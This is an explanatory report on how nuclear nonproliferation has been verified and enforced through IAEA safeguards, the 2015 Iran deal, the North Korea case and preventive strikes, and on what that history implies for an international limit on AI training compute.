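# Military Strikes, Sabotage and Sanctions Against Nuclear Programmes, and What They Imply for Limits on AI Training Compute

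## Nuclear limits and compute limits: the background

Nuclear nonproliferation is the effort to keep more states from acquiring nuclear weapons. Since 1970 it has relied on one main treaty, supported by inspectors, export controls and penalties. Diplomats call this system the nonproliferation regime. Some governments have also acted outside it. Israel bombed a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and another in Syria in 2007. The Stuxnet computer worm damaged centrifuges in Iran, and Iran's nuclear sites came under air attack in June 2025 and again in 2026.

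This history interests people who work on the governance of artificial intelligence (AI), because some of them want an international cap on the computing power used to train the most capable AI systems. Such a cap would hold only if someone noticed violations and acted on them in time to make a difference. Governments have tried to do both with nuclear technology for more than half a century, with mixed results. The question is how much of that experience applies to computers.

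### Two materials and one treaty

In practice a nuclear bomb needs either highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and both are hard to make. Natural uranium is almost entirely uranium-238, which cannot sustain the chain reaction in a bomb, and only about 0.7 percent uranium-235, which can. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, today mostly in centrifuges, fast-spinning cylinders that separate the slightly lighter atoms from the heavier ones. The same centrifuges can make reactor fuel and bomb material. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to 3 to 5 percent, while weapon designers want about 90 percent. Most of the work goes into removing uranium-238 at the start, so a plant that has reached 20 percent has done roughly nine-tenths of the work of reaching 90.

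Plutonium hardly occurs in nature. It forms in a reactor when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons, and a state that wants it for a weapon must remove the spent fuel and separate the plutonium chemically. That is why Israel saw a danger in the Iraqi and Syrian reactors. The long dispute with Iran has mostly been about centrifuges, which enrich uranium. A bomb needs only a small amount of either material. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, uses 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235, as its measure of how much might be enough for a first bomb.

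The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 1970, is an unequal bargain. The United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China, which had all exploded a nuclear device before 1967, may keep their weapons, but they promise not to pass any on and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Every other member promises never to acquire a nuclear weapon and accepts safeguards, which are the accounting, monitoring and inspections the IAEA uses to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. In return, these members keep their right to civilian nuclear technology. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, under a clause that lets a member leave on three months' notice.

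The Non-Proliferation Treaty bars its non-nuclear members from acquiring nuclear weapons and requires them to declare their nuclear material. It does not limit how much uranium they may enrich, or to what level, so a member can lawfully come quite close to a bomb as long as inspectors can account for all its material. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran did set numerical limits, capping enrichment at 3.67 percent and the stockpile of enriched uranium at 300 kilograms. A cap on AI training compute would also be a numerical limit, and in that respect its closest nuclear precedent is the Iran deal, which fared much worse than the treaty.

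### Who finds the facts and who decides on penalties

Governments founded the IAEA in 1957, before the Non-Proliferation Treaty existed, to promote peaceful nuclear energy and limit its military use. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) compares the agency with four other security arrangements and describes it as having wide powers to inspect but almost no power to punish. Its inspectors work under a Director General, who reports to a Board of Governors of 35 member states. Thirteen of the seats go to states with advanced nuclear technology, and the General Conference elects the other 22. If the Board concludes that a state has broken its obligations, it can refer the case to the UN Security Council. The Council can then authorise military action or impose sanctions, such as trade restrictions, travel bans and frozen assets. Each government has to put the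 sanctions into effect at home.

Inspectors establish what happened, the 35 governments on the IAEA's Board of Governors vote on whether it amounts to a breach, and the 15 governments on the UN Security Council decide how to respond. This separation lets inspectors stick to evidence, but it also takes time. An Iranian opposition group exposed secret nuclear work in 2002, IAEA inspections confirmed violations, and the Council passed its first sanctions at the end of 2006.

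The second problem, which matters more for AI, is that each of the Council's five permanent members can veto a penalty. The treaty allows the same five states to keep nuclear weapons, so the Council has never had to enforce the treaty's ban on acquiring them against a state with a veto. A cap on AI training would have to bind the United States and China before anyone else, and both have a veto.

### Chips, training runs and FLOP

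Compute is the computing power used to train or run AI systems. It comes from AI chips, processors that do enormous numbers of simple multiplications and additions in parallel. Companies install tens of thousands of these chips in data centres and connect them so they can work on a single job. The biggest such job is a training run. A model starts as a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, with no useful values. During training, the chips pass text or other data through the model, measure the error in its output, and adjust the parameters slightly to reduce it. They repeat this for weeks or months.

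Engineers count the size of a run in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. (FLOPS, with a capital S at the end, is a speed: operations per second.) A common rule of thumb for language models multiplies the number of parameters by the number of text fragments in the training data, and the result by six. A model with a trillion parameters and 15 trillion fragments of text needs about

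6 × 10¹² × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, performs around 10¹⁵ operations a second at best and perhaps 40 percent of that in a real training run. Twenty thousand of them would need a little over four months to train this model, and a hundred thousand would need less than four weeks.

Frontier training runs, which use about as much compute as those for the most capable models of the day, have grown very quickly. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, puts the training compute for OpenAI's GPT-2 at 2 × 10²¹ FLOP and for GPT-4, released four years later, at 2 × 10²⁵, ten thousand times as much. Belfield thought another ten-thousandfold increase was possible by 2030, in a data centre drawing five gigawatts, about as much power as a city of a million people.

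Advocates of a cap worry about what a model can do, but they accept compute as a stand-in because capability is so hard to regulate directly. Belfield points out that developers often learn what a model can do only after training it, or even after releasing it, by which time someone may have misused or stolen it. But a regulator can ask how many FLOP a training run will use before it begins. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), who want a worldwide "pause button" for large training runs, add in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* that tests for dangerous abilities miss the dangers nobody thought to test for. They call a compute threshold a pragmatic but indirect proxy for risk.

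Compute is also physical and comes from few suppliers. According to Belfield, each of the dual-use goods controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a group of exporting states, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in AI chip production depend on one to three companies. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, calls compute the most important ingredient of frontier AI, but it does so in a paper urging the United States to protect its lead in compute over China.

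A fixed number of FLOP produces a more capable model as training methods improve, so a compute threshold becomes outdated, whereas 25 kilograms of uranium-235 will be as dangerous in 2040 as they were in 1970. Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that an expert panel regularly revise the threshold, adjusting it when a new model matches the previous best with less compute. That might work if methods improved slowly. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors. If Amodei is right, a panel that meets once a year could find its threshold out of date at every meeting. Belfield also grants that the case for governing AI through compute weakens if algorithms improve a great deal, or if developers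 can spread a training run across distant sites.

Compute thresholds already exist in law. The European Union's AI Act set one at 10²⁵ FLOP, and a US executive order set another at 10²⁶ before President Trump revoked it in 2025. Developers above these thresholds had to do things such as notify the authorities or report test results, but they could continue training. A compute limit in the stricter sense forbids training runs above a set number of FLOP, or requires permission for them.

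### The chain behind an enforced limit

Al Ramiah and colleagues divide the problem into governance, enforcement and verification, and compare these to taxation: the tax code defines what people owe, employers withhold it from wages, and auditors check afterwards. They argue that people ignore rules that nobody enforces, that enforcement without checks invites secret cheating, and that auditors need clear rules to measure against. This seems right, but states are in a different position from taxpayers. A taxpayer can dispute a bill in court and is in good standing again after paying it, whereas states seldom have a court that they all obey and don't always believe that complying will help. A limit on states therefore needs five things: a clear line, detection, a judgment that a breach occurred, a timely response, and a way back to compliance.

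A clear limit lets a government know whether it is complying. Iran and the United States have argued for two decades over whether the right to peaceful nuclear technology includes enrichment, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not settle the question. A training limit set in FLOP looks more exact, but the parties would still have to agree on whether further training of a finished model counts towards its total.

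Unless violations can be detected, a limit is only a statement of intent. States that joined the Biological Weapons Convention renounced such weapons but created no inspectorate, and the Soviet Union ran a secret weapons programme until defectors revealed it, as Wasil and colleagues recount. Nuclear inspectors are much better at detecting violations at sites a state has declared than at undeclared facilities, which the state was obliged to report but did not. They had never visited Syria's undeclared reactor when Israel destroyed it.

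Somebody then has to judge that the evidence amounts to a breach, and enough other governments have to accept that judgment. The IAEA's Board has the job of judging breaches involving nuclear material, but no international body has that job for AI training.

The response has to come in time. Enforcement covers whatever others do to a violator to stop or punish a breach, from cutting off trade to using force, and how much of it is useful depends on two intervals. Breakout time runs from a state's decision to break the limit until it has the forbidden thing. The response window is what remains of it once others have detected the breach:

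response window = breakout time − time until detection.

If breakout takes twelve months and inspectors notice after two, other governments have ten months to agree on a verdict and act on it.

The time to respond to a violation of a compute limit could be very short. Al Ramiah and colleagues mention that regulatory proposals often use 10²⁰ FLOPS for the capacity of a computing cluster and 10²⁵ FLOP for an initial ceiling on a training run. A cluster of that capacity would pass the ceiling in 10⁵ seconds, or about 28 hours, at full speed, and in perhaps three days at a realistic speed. The Security Council took about four years to act on Iran. The comparison is a little unfair, since a cluster of this size takes far longer to build than to run, and a watchful regime would count from the start of construction. But it suggests that a compute limit would have to catch most violations at the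 building site or in the chip trade, because a diplomatic response to a run already under way would probably come after it had finished.

The last link, the way back, matters because a government that expects punishment whether or not it complies has little reason to comply. Threats therefore work only together with assurance, a believable promise that a state that keeps the rules will not be punished. According to the IAEA, Iran was keeping to the 2015 deal when the United States withdrew in 2018 and brought back its sanctions. Wasil and colleagues write that Iran continued to comply for a while, then complied less and less as the sanctions grew heavier.

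### The politics in December 2026

No binding international limit on training compute exists, but calls for some kind of international control have multiplied, several of them within a few days. On 23 November, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged states to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The elements he listed, in the UN report that allAfrica carried as *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), include common approaches to testing, transparency requirements and independent evaluation of advanced models, but not a ceiling on compute. A day later he told the Security Council that people trust nuclear energy, aviation and medicine because governments held their makers to account, as Xinhua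 reported in *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so someone else will have to pursue the one-year deadline.

The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, followed on 30 November with *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), a statement from the Prime Minister's Office. He called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI systems, and announced that Britain would seek a "Manchester Compact" during its 2027 presidency of the G20. The compact's proposed guardrails include disclosure of risks and checks by independent experts, but again no limit on training. President Emmanuel Macron of France came closer to naming a penalty, arguing in a video message to the Barbados summit that companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call, a voluntary declaration on AI security, to gain access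 to markets.

Industry leaders disagree. Amodei's September plan has three steps: outside evaluators inside companies, coordination among democracies on the pace of development, and an attempt at coordination with authoritarian governments that takes seriously the difficulty of verifying compliance. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he adds an outline for legislation, including speed limits on AI that improves itself. He rejects a stop or a pause as infeasible and undesirable, and wants the United States to keep its controls on chip exports to China. Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman have also asked for time to let safety measures catch up. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells the chips that a compute limit would restrict, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta have played down the danger, as Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with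 tech executives*.

The US government has so far chosen voluntary measures. On 29 September Trump and the heads of several AI companies signed an accord that provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a review committee on each company's board. Trump called the accord "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Its text leaves open the possibility that some of these steps will later become law.

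In September, the United States and China agreed to hold regular talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) likens the channel to the nuclear hotline. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, five years before they signed the Nonproliferation Treaty. Before Trump's planned November meeting with President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the two sides also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. But Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead (ChinaTechNews, *US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

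## What nuclear inspectors can establish, and how fast

The IAEA's inspectors are responsible for noticing breaches involving nuclear material in time, and they have more than sixty years of practice. They have set numerical targets for how much missing material they should be able to notice and how soon. They do some parts of the job very well, but they do others poorly or cannot do them at all.

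### From a declaration to the Security Council

Safeguards begin with a declaration. A state without nuclear weapons that joins the Non-Proliferation Treaty signs a safeguards agreement and sends the IAEA an initial report on all its nuclear material, along with the design of each nuclear plant. According to the IAEA's 2022 safeguards glossary, the state must send the first details of a new plant as soon as it decides to build one. Inspectors then visit and compare the building with what the state submitted. *Understanding IAEA Safeguards*, a tutorial from the American non-profit NTI, calls this step design information verification.

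Next comes accounting, which the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International describes as the basic method of the whole system. It resembles stocktaking in a warehouse. The operator records what comes in and what goes out, and from time to time measures what is actually there while inspectors check the result:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − measured closing stock.

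For fuel rods in a storage pond, the gap between the records and the stock should be zero, since inspectors can count the rods. For a plant that handles uranium as gas or powder, it hardly ever is, because some material clings to the pipes and every instrument has some error. Inspectors therefore ask whether the gap is larger than measurement error can explain. They can't measure everything, so they take samples, and the IAEA's 2001 glossary gives the odds they aim for. They sample enough to have a 90 percent chance of detecting a given loss when they want high confidence, and accept a 20 percent chance when low confidence is enough. They usually hold the risk of a false alarm to 5 percent or less, but even that could mean one false alarm in every twenty stocktakings where nothing is missing, so they ask about a discrepancy before accusing anyone.

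Between visits, inspectors rely on seals and cameras. A seal on a container shows whether anyone has opened it, and a camera over a fuel pond records whether anyone has moved anything. As long as both are intact, inspectors can trust their last measurement without repeating it. They call an unbroken record of where material or equipment is "continuity of knowledge". If the record breaks, they have to rebuild it from whatever evidence remains.

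Inspectors also wipe surfaces and send the wipes to laboratories, which look for microscopic particles of uranium or plutonium. This method can expose a false declaration as well as a false inventory. If an operator declares that a plant enriches uranium to 4 percent and the wipes pick up particles enriched to 60 percent, the operator has to explain the difference.

The 2001 glossary also counts refused access, a broken seal and an unreported change to a plant as possible anomalies, so inspectors can raise the alarm without finding a bomb or even missing material. A clause of the IAEA's statute, attached to its *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) on North Korea, sets out what happens if the problem persists. Once the Board of Governors receives a report of non-compliance, it calls on the state to comply immediately and reports the breach to all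 member states, the Security Council and the General Assembly. North Korea's safeguards agreement also let the Board go to the Security Council if the IAEA merely could not verify that all the material was still in peaceful use, so a state can't avoid referral just by withholding information from inspectors.

### How much material, and how soon

Safeguards are officially meant to provide timely detection if significant quantities of nuclear material are diverted, but for years nobody had defined "timely" or "significant". In 1977 an advisory group of technical experts proposed figures for both, as provisional guidelines for planning inspections (Cochran 2005, *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*). The IAEA has used those figures ever since.

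The IAEA uses the term "significant quantity" for the amount of nuclear material that might be enough for a first bomb. For material that a state could use in a weapon without further enrichment, this is 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235. These figures allow for manufacturing losses, so they differ from a critical mass, which is the smallest amount that can sustain a chain reaction. For uranium enriched to less than 20 percent, the significant quantity is 75 kilograms of uranium-235, and for natural uranium it is 10 tonnes of uranium.

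The deadline depends on conversion time, the IAEA's estimate of how long a state would need to turn diverted material into the metal parts of a bomb. The estimate is pessimistic on purpose. It assumes that the state already has every workshop it needs and has built and tested all the non-nuclear parts, so that only the material is missing. The IAEA sets its detection goals with these times in mind:

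| Material | Conversion time | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7 to 10 days | 1 month |
| The same, as pure compounds | 1 to 3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same, inside spent fuel | 1 to 3 months | 3 months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20 percent, or natural | 3 to 12 months | 1 year |

The goals determine how often inspectors visit. They can check natural uranium once a year, because a state would need months to do anything dangerous with it, but they should check highly enriched uranium every month. They have been unable to make these monthly checks in Iran since June 2025, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). The IAEA may allow longer intervals in countries that have earned more trust.

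The same reasoning would be hard to apply to a cap on training compute. If a cluster can exceed the cap in about three days, inspectors need to check it every day or two. They could hardly visit many sites that often, so a regime would probably need permanently installed monitoring instruments.

Even for nuclear material, the one-month deadline for detection is longer than the 7 to 10 days in the top row, which Cochran finds puzzling. He adds that even detection within days would leave too little time for diplomatic pressure, or for the IAEA's staff to finish a report to the Board. In the worst case, the state finishes its bomb parts about three weeks before the inspectors' deadline. Few states would be as well prepared as the IAEA assumes, and safeguards are also meant to deter, which they can do even if detection would come late. But monthly visits alone don't leave enough time to stop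 a state that has everything else ready.

### Breakout time and the one-year target

The negotiators of the 2015 Iran deal addressed this by making the route to a bomb longer. They used breakout time as their measure, meaning the time Iran would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. The Arms Control Association's *Understanding Breakout Calculations* points out that this excludes the time needed to design and build the bomb itself. Estimates of that extra time vary widely. Findlay (2024), in *Iran and Nuclear Verification*, cites one analyst who put it at one to two years and an American general who expected several months.

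Before the deal, Iran's breakout time was two to three months. The deal raised it to at least a year, for at least ten years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress. An earlier edition notes that the agreement does not explicitly require a year. The figure follows from the agreement's limits on equipment and material. Iran could run 5,060 centrifuges of its oldest type at Natanz, its main enrichment plant. The 300-kilogram cap on its stockpile applied to uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges spin. 300 kilograms of the gas contains 202.8 kilograms of uranium. At the permitted enrichment of 3.67 percent, about 7.4 kilograms of that is uranium-235, a tenth of the significant quantity for uranium at that level. The centrifuges could make about 100 kilograms of the gas a month, so Iran would have reached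 the cap every three months unless it kept diluting or exporting its product.

Monthly checks would then have left other governments most of a year to respond, but the arrangement was due to expire. In Senate testimony titled *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA)*, the deal's official name, Albright (2015) warned that breakout time could shrink to days after year 15. He was a former weapons inspector and was neutral on whether Congress should support the deal.

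Iran's breakout time shrank much sooner, after the deal broke down. In March 2022 a State Department official put it at as little as one week, and in May 2025 the Pentagon's intelligence agency put it at "probably less than one week". The Congressional Research Service explains that by then a return to the old limits would no longer have restored the full year, because Iran had learned to run better centrifuges. Its engineers would have kept that knowledge even if Iran had given up the machines.

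All these estimates assume that Iran would use its declared plants, where the IAEA would almost certainly catch it. The Congressional Research Service thinks Iran would probably use secret ones. The one-year target therefore applied to the route a careful cheater was least likely to take, though closing that route forced a cheater onto a harder one.

### Declared material, hidden sites and intentions

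Governments want inspectors to tell them whether all the declared material is still there, whether the state has undeclared sites, and what the state intends to do. Inspectors are most confident about the declared material, and can express that confidence as a percentage. They do this work on a very large scale, as Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports. The IAEA words its findings carefully. For India, Israel and Pakistan, where it safeguards only particular items and sites, it concludes only that those remained in peaceful use.

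Hidden sites are harder to rule out. The IAEA's strongest finding about a country, the "broader conclusion", is that all nuclear material there remains in peaceful activities. Inspectors can reach it only if they have found no indication of undeclared material or activities, but some could still exist. The Arms Control Association's *How the Iran Deal Prevents a Covert Nuclear Weapons Program* says it is difficult to prove that something is absent, especially in a country as large as Iran. Inspectors also had reason to worry about Iran because it had failed to declare, as the rules required, three of the four facilities where it had enriched uranium by 2015 (Acton 2015, *Iran Ain't Gonna Sneak Out Under This Deal*).

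Inspectors don't try to establish a state's intentions. They analyse the routes by which it could obtain bomb material, but the IAEA's glossary says that this involves no judgement about whether the state means to take one. They also don't have to prove a motive, because the rules cover diversion to weapons or "for purposes unknown". This keeps inspectors out of arguments they could not win, but governments still have to guess at intentions, which are what they most want to know. Findlay believes that Iran was sincere when it accepted the 2015 deal, and also that its leaders presumably hoped to gain experience that would bring them closer to a bomb. An inspector could not tell these motives apart by looking at a centrifuge hall.

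### Iraq, North Korea and the Additional Protocol

For its first few decades, the IAEA concentrated on the nuclear material that states declared. In the 1980s its inspectors checked what Iraq had declared while Iraq ran a secret weapons programme, which they uncovered only after the 1991 Gulf War. Bytchkov and Carlson (2024), in a study of safeguards culture, date the most significant changes in the system to the years after 1991. Inspectors then had to check whether declarations were complete as well as correct.

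The IAEA's agreements already allowed special inspections, beyond the routine schedule or at further locations, when the information a state provided was not adequate. This power was tested in North Korea, which had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 but brought its safeguards agreement into force only in April 1992. In May it declared a small amount of plutonium, which it said it had separated from spent fuel in a single campaign in 1990. Inspectors sampled the plutonium and the waste from the process, and by July they had found that the two did not match. Either sample would have been hard to reconcile with North Korea's account of the fuel, and together they suggested that there was undeclared plutonium. The IAEA could not say whether it was grams or kilograms.

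The missing evidence was probably in the waste. In September North Korea let IAEA officials briefly visit a building under military control that appeared to have one storey. Later information indicated that it also had a level below ground. North Korea refused a second visit, saying that the site was military and the IAEA was relying on information from a third party. On 9 February 1993 the Director General formally requested a special inspection of two sites. North Korea cited a joint American and South Korean military exercise, declared a "state of semi war", and on 12 March announced that it would leave the treaty. On 1 April the Board found North Korea in non-compliance and referred the case to the Security Council.

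Inspectors took about two months to spot the problem, and the Board ruled 51 days after the request for a special inspection. That was quick by the standards of international diplomacy, and the delay came afterwards. On 11 May the Security Council called on North Korea to comply but imposed no penalty. In June North Korea suspended its withdrawal, but it admitted inspectors only for limited work. The following spring, according to the IAEA's account, it unloaded its reactor in a way that kept inspectors from reconstructing the fuel's history. A deal with the United States in October 1994 then froze the known plutonium plants. Inspectors monitored the freeze until December 2002, when North Korea cut their seals, disabled their cameras and ordered them out. Inspectors never verified the declaration of May 1992.

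The IAEA drew on both cases when it rewrote its rules. In 1993 it started Programme 93+2, which sorted possible reforms by whether existing agreements already allowed them. Those agreements allowed inspectors to start wiping surfaces for particles at places they were already entitled to visit. Wider access needed new consent from states, so in May 1997 the Board approved a model agreement called the Additional Protocol. A state that accepts it declares much more, including its uranium mines, and lets inspectors visit more places, sometimes at 24 hours' notice. The extra information helps inspectors spot inconsistencies and work out where a hidden plant might be. However, the Additional Protocol binds only states that accept it, and Albright complains that it attaches no immediate consequence to a refusal.

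### The inspection terms of the 2015 deal

The 2015 deal filled that gap for Iran and went further. Iran agreed to apply the Additional Protocol provisionally and to accept extra monitoring in return for sanctions relief. The terms appear in an annex to the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231*, which endorsed the deal in July 2015. For 15 years Iran would enrich uranium only at Natanz, where inspectors could visit every day. Instruments would measure enrichment levels as the gas flowed, and electronic seals would transmit their status. According to *How Will Inspections Work in Iran under the Nuclear Deal?* (Chin and Lincy, 2015), earlier methods had required people to collect the data by hand and get it to Vienna, which took days. Iran would also increase the number of inspectors it accepted to between 130 and 150.

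The deal also covered the supply chain. Inspectors could monitor uranium ore concentrate for 25 years and centrifuge rotor tubes and bellows for 20. Imports of nuclear equipment needed approval through a special channel. Acton explains that a secret enrichment plant needs uranium and centrifuges, so if inspectors track the declared supply of both, the builder has to find a secret supply as well. Each purchase is another chance for someone to notice, and an undeclared import would itself be strong evidence, even if nobody had found the plant.

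Access to suspected sites caused the biggest argument. If the IAEA had concerns about an undeclared location, it would first explain them and ask Iran for clarification. If the answer did not satisfy it, it could request access in writing, and a clock would start:

- Iran and the IAEA had 14 days to agree on access or on some other way to resolve the concern.
- If they failed, a commission of the deal's eight members had 7 days to advise on a solution, by consensus or by at least five votes.
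- Iran then had 3 days to carry it out.

These periods add up to 24 days. The commission consisted of Iran, China, Russia, the United States, Britain, France, Germany and the European Union. The five Western members could outvote the other three, but only if all five voted the same way.

Critics had expected something faster. Ernest Moniz, the US energy secretary and one of the negotiators, had spoken in April of access "anytime, anywhere", and the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Delayed Inspections* complained that the final text was very different from the outline the parties had announced that month. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, compared the procedure to giving a drug dealer 24 days' warning of a search, in remarks reported by NPR (Welna 2015). Albright made the case more carefully. He described the 24 days as a compromise between Iran, which had wanted three months, and governments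 that wanted a few days at most. He thought Iran could not hide a large plant in that time but might move or disguise smaller work.

Acton replied that nuclear material lingers. Iran spent months cleaning the Kalaye Electric workshop after it was exposed, and Syria tried to clean up the site of its bombed reactor. Inspectors still found nuclear particles at both places, which helped persuade the Board to rule against both countries. Acton concluded that inspectors would have little difficulty finding traces after only 24 days.

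The two experts disagree less than the public quarrel suggested, since both thought a large plant would be detected. Acton's argument seems right wherever someone has handled uranium or plutonium in quantity. It is weaker for a small installation designed for quick removal, and it does not apply to weapons work that involves no nuclear material, because such work leaves no nuclear traces. But inspectors can demand access only to places they already suspect. Acton grants that small centrifuge plants are hard to find, and even a right to enter any building within an hour would not help inspectors work out which one to enter.

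The procedure also had the merit of a deadline, which the argument about its length tended to obscure. North Korea had been able to put off a special inspection indefinitely, but if Iran still refused on day 25, it would be in breach and the other parties could bring back sanctions. Albright gave the deal credit for this, but he also wanted to penalise delay by slowing nuclear cooperation with Iran as soon as it held inspectors up for more than 24 hours.

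Iran began to breach the nuclear deal's limits in 2019, a year after the United States left the deal. It did so openly, so the breaches were not hard to detect. Findlay explains that Iran was open about them because it wanted to press the Europeans to deliver the promised sanctions relief. Iran then restricted the monitoring as well, and by early 2024 it had removed equipment, barred several experienced inspectors and dismantled almost all of the special monitoring arrangements it had accepted in 2015.

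## Preventive force: what it is, when states use it, and whether it is lawful

When inspectors can no longer monitor a nuclear programme, as happened in North Korea and later in Iran, other governments may consider bombing it. Governments that carry out such strikes usually call them self-defence. Most international lawyers disagree, and much of the argument is about how imminent the threat has to be.

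### Prevention, pre-emption and the cases in between

A pre-emptive strike hits an opponent that seems about to attack, while a preventive strike hits one that may become dangerous later. The standard example of pre-emption is Israel's destruction of the Egyptian air force in June 1967, when Egypt had massed troops in Sinai, though historians still argue about whether Egypt meant to attack. Israel's raid on the Iraqi reactor Osirak in 1981 was preventive, since the reactor had not started up and Iraq had no bomb. A state without nuclear weapons can't be about to use them, so nearly every attack on a nuclear programme outside a war is preventive, even if the attacker calls it pre-emptive.

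Force counts as authorised enforcement if the UN Security Council has approved it against a state that broke its obligations, and as retaliation if it responds to an attack that has already happened. According to the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, Libya wanted to retaliate for Israel's strike on Osirak by bombing the Israeli nuclear plant at Dimona, but Iraq and the Soviet Union showed little interest in helping. Sabotage is covert damage done by agents or by software such as Stuxnet. The word describes a method, so sabotage can be preventive too.

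Wartime strikes are harder to classify. Iran bombed Osirak in September 1980, days after Iraq had invaded. Iran was defending itself, but the unfinished reactor posed no danger in that war, so the purpose was at least partly preventive. In 1991 the United States bombed Iraqi nuclear sites during the war to drive Iraq out of Kuwait. The Security Council had authorised that war, but the authorisation did not mention nuclear sites. In January 1993 the United States hit the Zaafaraniyah enrichment plant with missiles to punish Iraq for obstructing UN inspectors. Both that strike and the American and British bombing of December 1998 look like enforcement, but Russia and China denied that the Council had authorised the 1998 attack.

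### When governments consider a strike

Fuhrmann counts more than a dozen attacks on nuclear sites or materials in non-nuclear states since 1941, only a handful of them outside a war. States also considered many other attacks that they did not carry out. In the 1970s the Soviet Union asked the United States to help it attack a South African nuclear plant. In the 1980s India's prime minister Indira Gandhi approved a raid on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta, then called it off at the last minute. Pakistan considered attacking Indian sites in 1984.

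In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) collected every case they could find between 1941 and 2000 in which one state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it, and tested what set those pairs of states apart. An attack or a serious plan was more likely if the two states had been in a violent conflict before, if the target's government was highly authoritarian, or if their foreign policies diverged. Fuhrmann offers Algeria as a contrast. It may have wanted a bomb and was on poor terms with Israel, but the two had never fought a major war, and Israel did not attack its reactors.

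The result for earlier conflict is statistically solid but imprecise. Fuhrmann and Kreps estimated a coefficient of 2.845 with a standard error of 1.006. If past conflict made no difference, a result that far from zero would turn up about once in 200 tries. The 95 percent range is wide, from roughly 0.9 to 4.8, so the data show that old enemies are more likely to consider an attack, but not exactly how much more likely. Another team reran the data and code in 2020 and got the same numbers, which rules out a calculation error but does not check how Fuhrmann and Kreps classified their cases.

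Fuhrmann and Kreps's most surprising finding, reported in a working paper (2009), is that neither the prospect of military retaliation nor fear of international condemnation seemed to deter attackers. Yet in his own survey, Fuhrmann attributes several cancelled strikes to those fears. Indian officials worried that the world would condemn them, and American officials thought the consequences of attacking China and North Korea would be too severe. This may be partly because the data set counts serious planning as well as actual attacks. A government that plans a raid and then drops it for fear of retaliation still counts as a positive case, so the study is better at explaining why governments become interested in a strike than why they give one up.

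The study has other limits. Cases of "serious consideration" come to light when archives open, and American archives are much more open than Russian or Chinese ones. The role of authoritarian government is also hard to separate from that of alliances, because many democracies that built or considered a bomb were on friendly terms with the countries best able to stop them. The data end in 2000, so they exclude the later strikes on Syria and Iran.

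Sobek, Foster and Robison used different data and reached a compatible result, that a state's risk of being attacked rises as it gets closer to a nuclear weapon. In the bargaining model behind *Replication Data for: Unfair fights*, preventive conflict is more likely when the attacker starts out much stronger, and it is not especially dangerous for a rising state to draw level with its rival. If the model is right, Israel's raids on Iraq and Syria are a poor guide to how the United States and China would treat each other over a limit on AI training.

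### China, 1963–64

American officials considered a strike on China's nuclear programme in 1963. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) describes the planning using declassified files. In January, the US national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, told the head of the CIA that President John F. Kennedy thought a Chinese bomb would be intolerable. In April, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, submitted options ranging from propaganda to blockade, air attack and the use of a nuclear weapon. But their acting chairman, Curtis LeMay, called overt force unrealistic. China might sign a test ban under pressure and then ignore it, and if the United States acted alone, it risked retaliation and a wider war. The Chiefs thought China might give in quickly if the Soviet Union cooperated with the United States.

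So in July 1963 Kennedy told his envoy Averell Harriman, who was in Moscow to negotiate the test ban treaty, to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act against the Chinese programme or accept American action. Khrushchev played down the danger and said that having the bomb would make China more restrained. In September Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's president, offered to send commandos instead. Kennedy asked whether China would simply shoot down their planes. He had approved the failed Bay of Pigs landing in Cuba two years earlier and did not want another plan based on hope.

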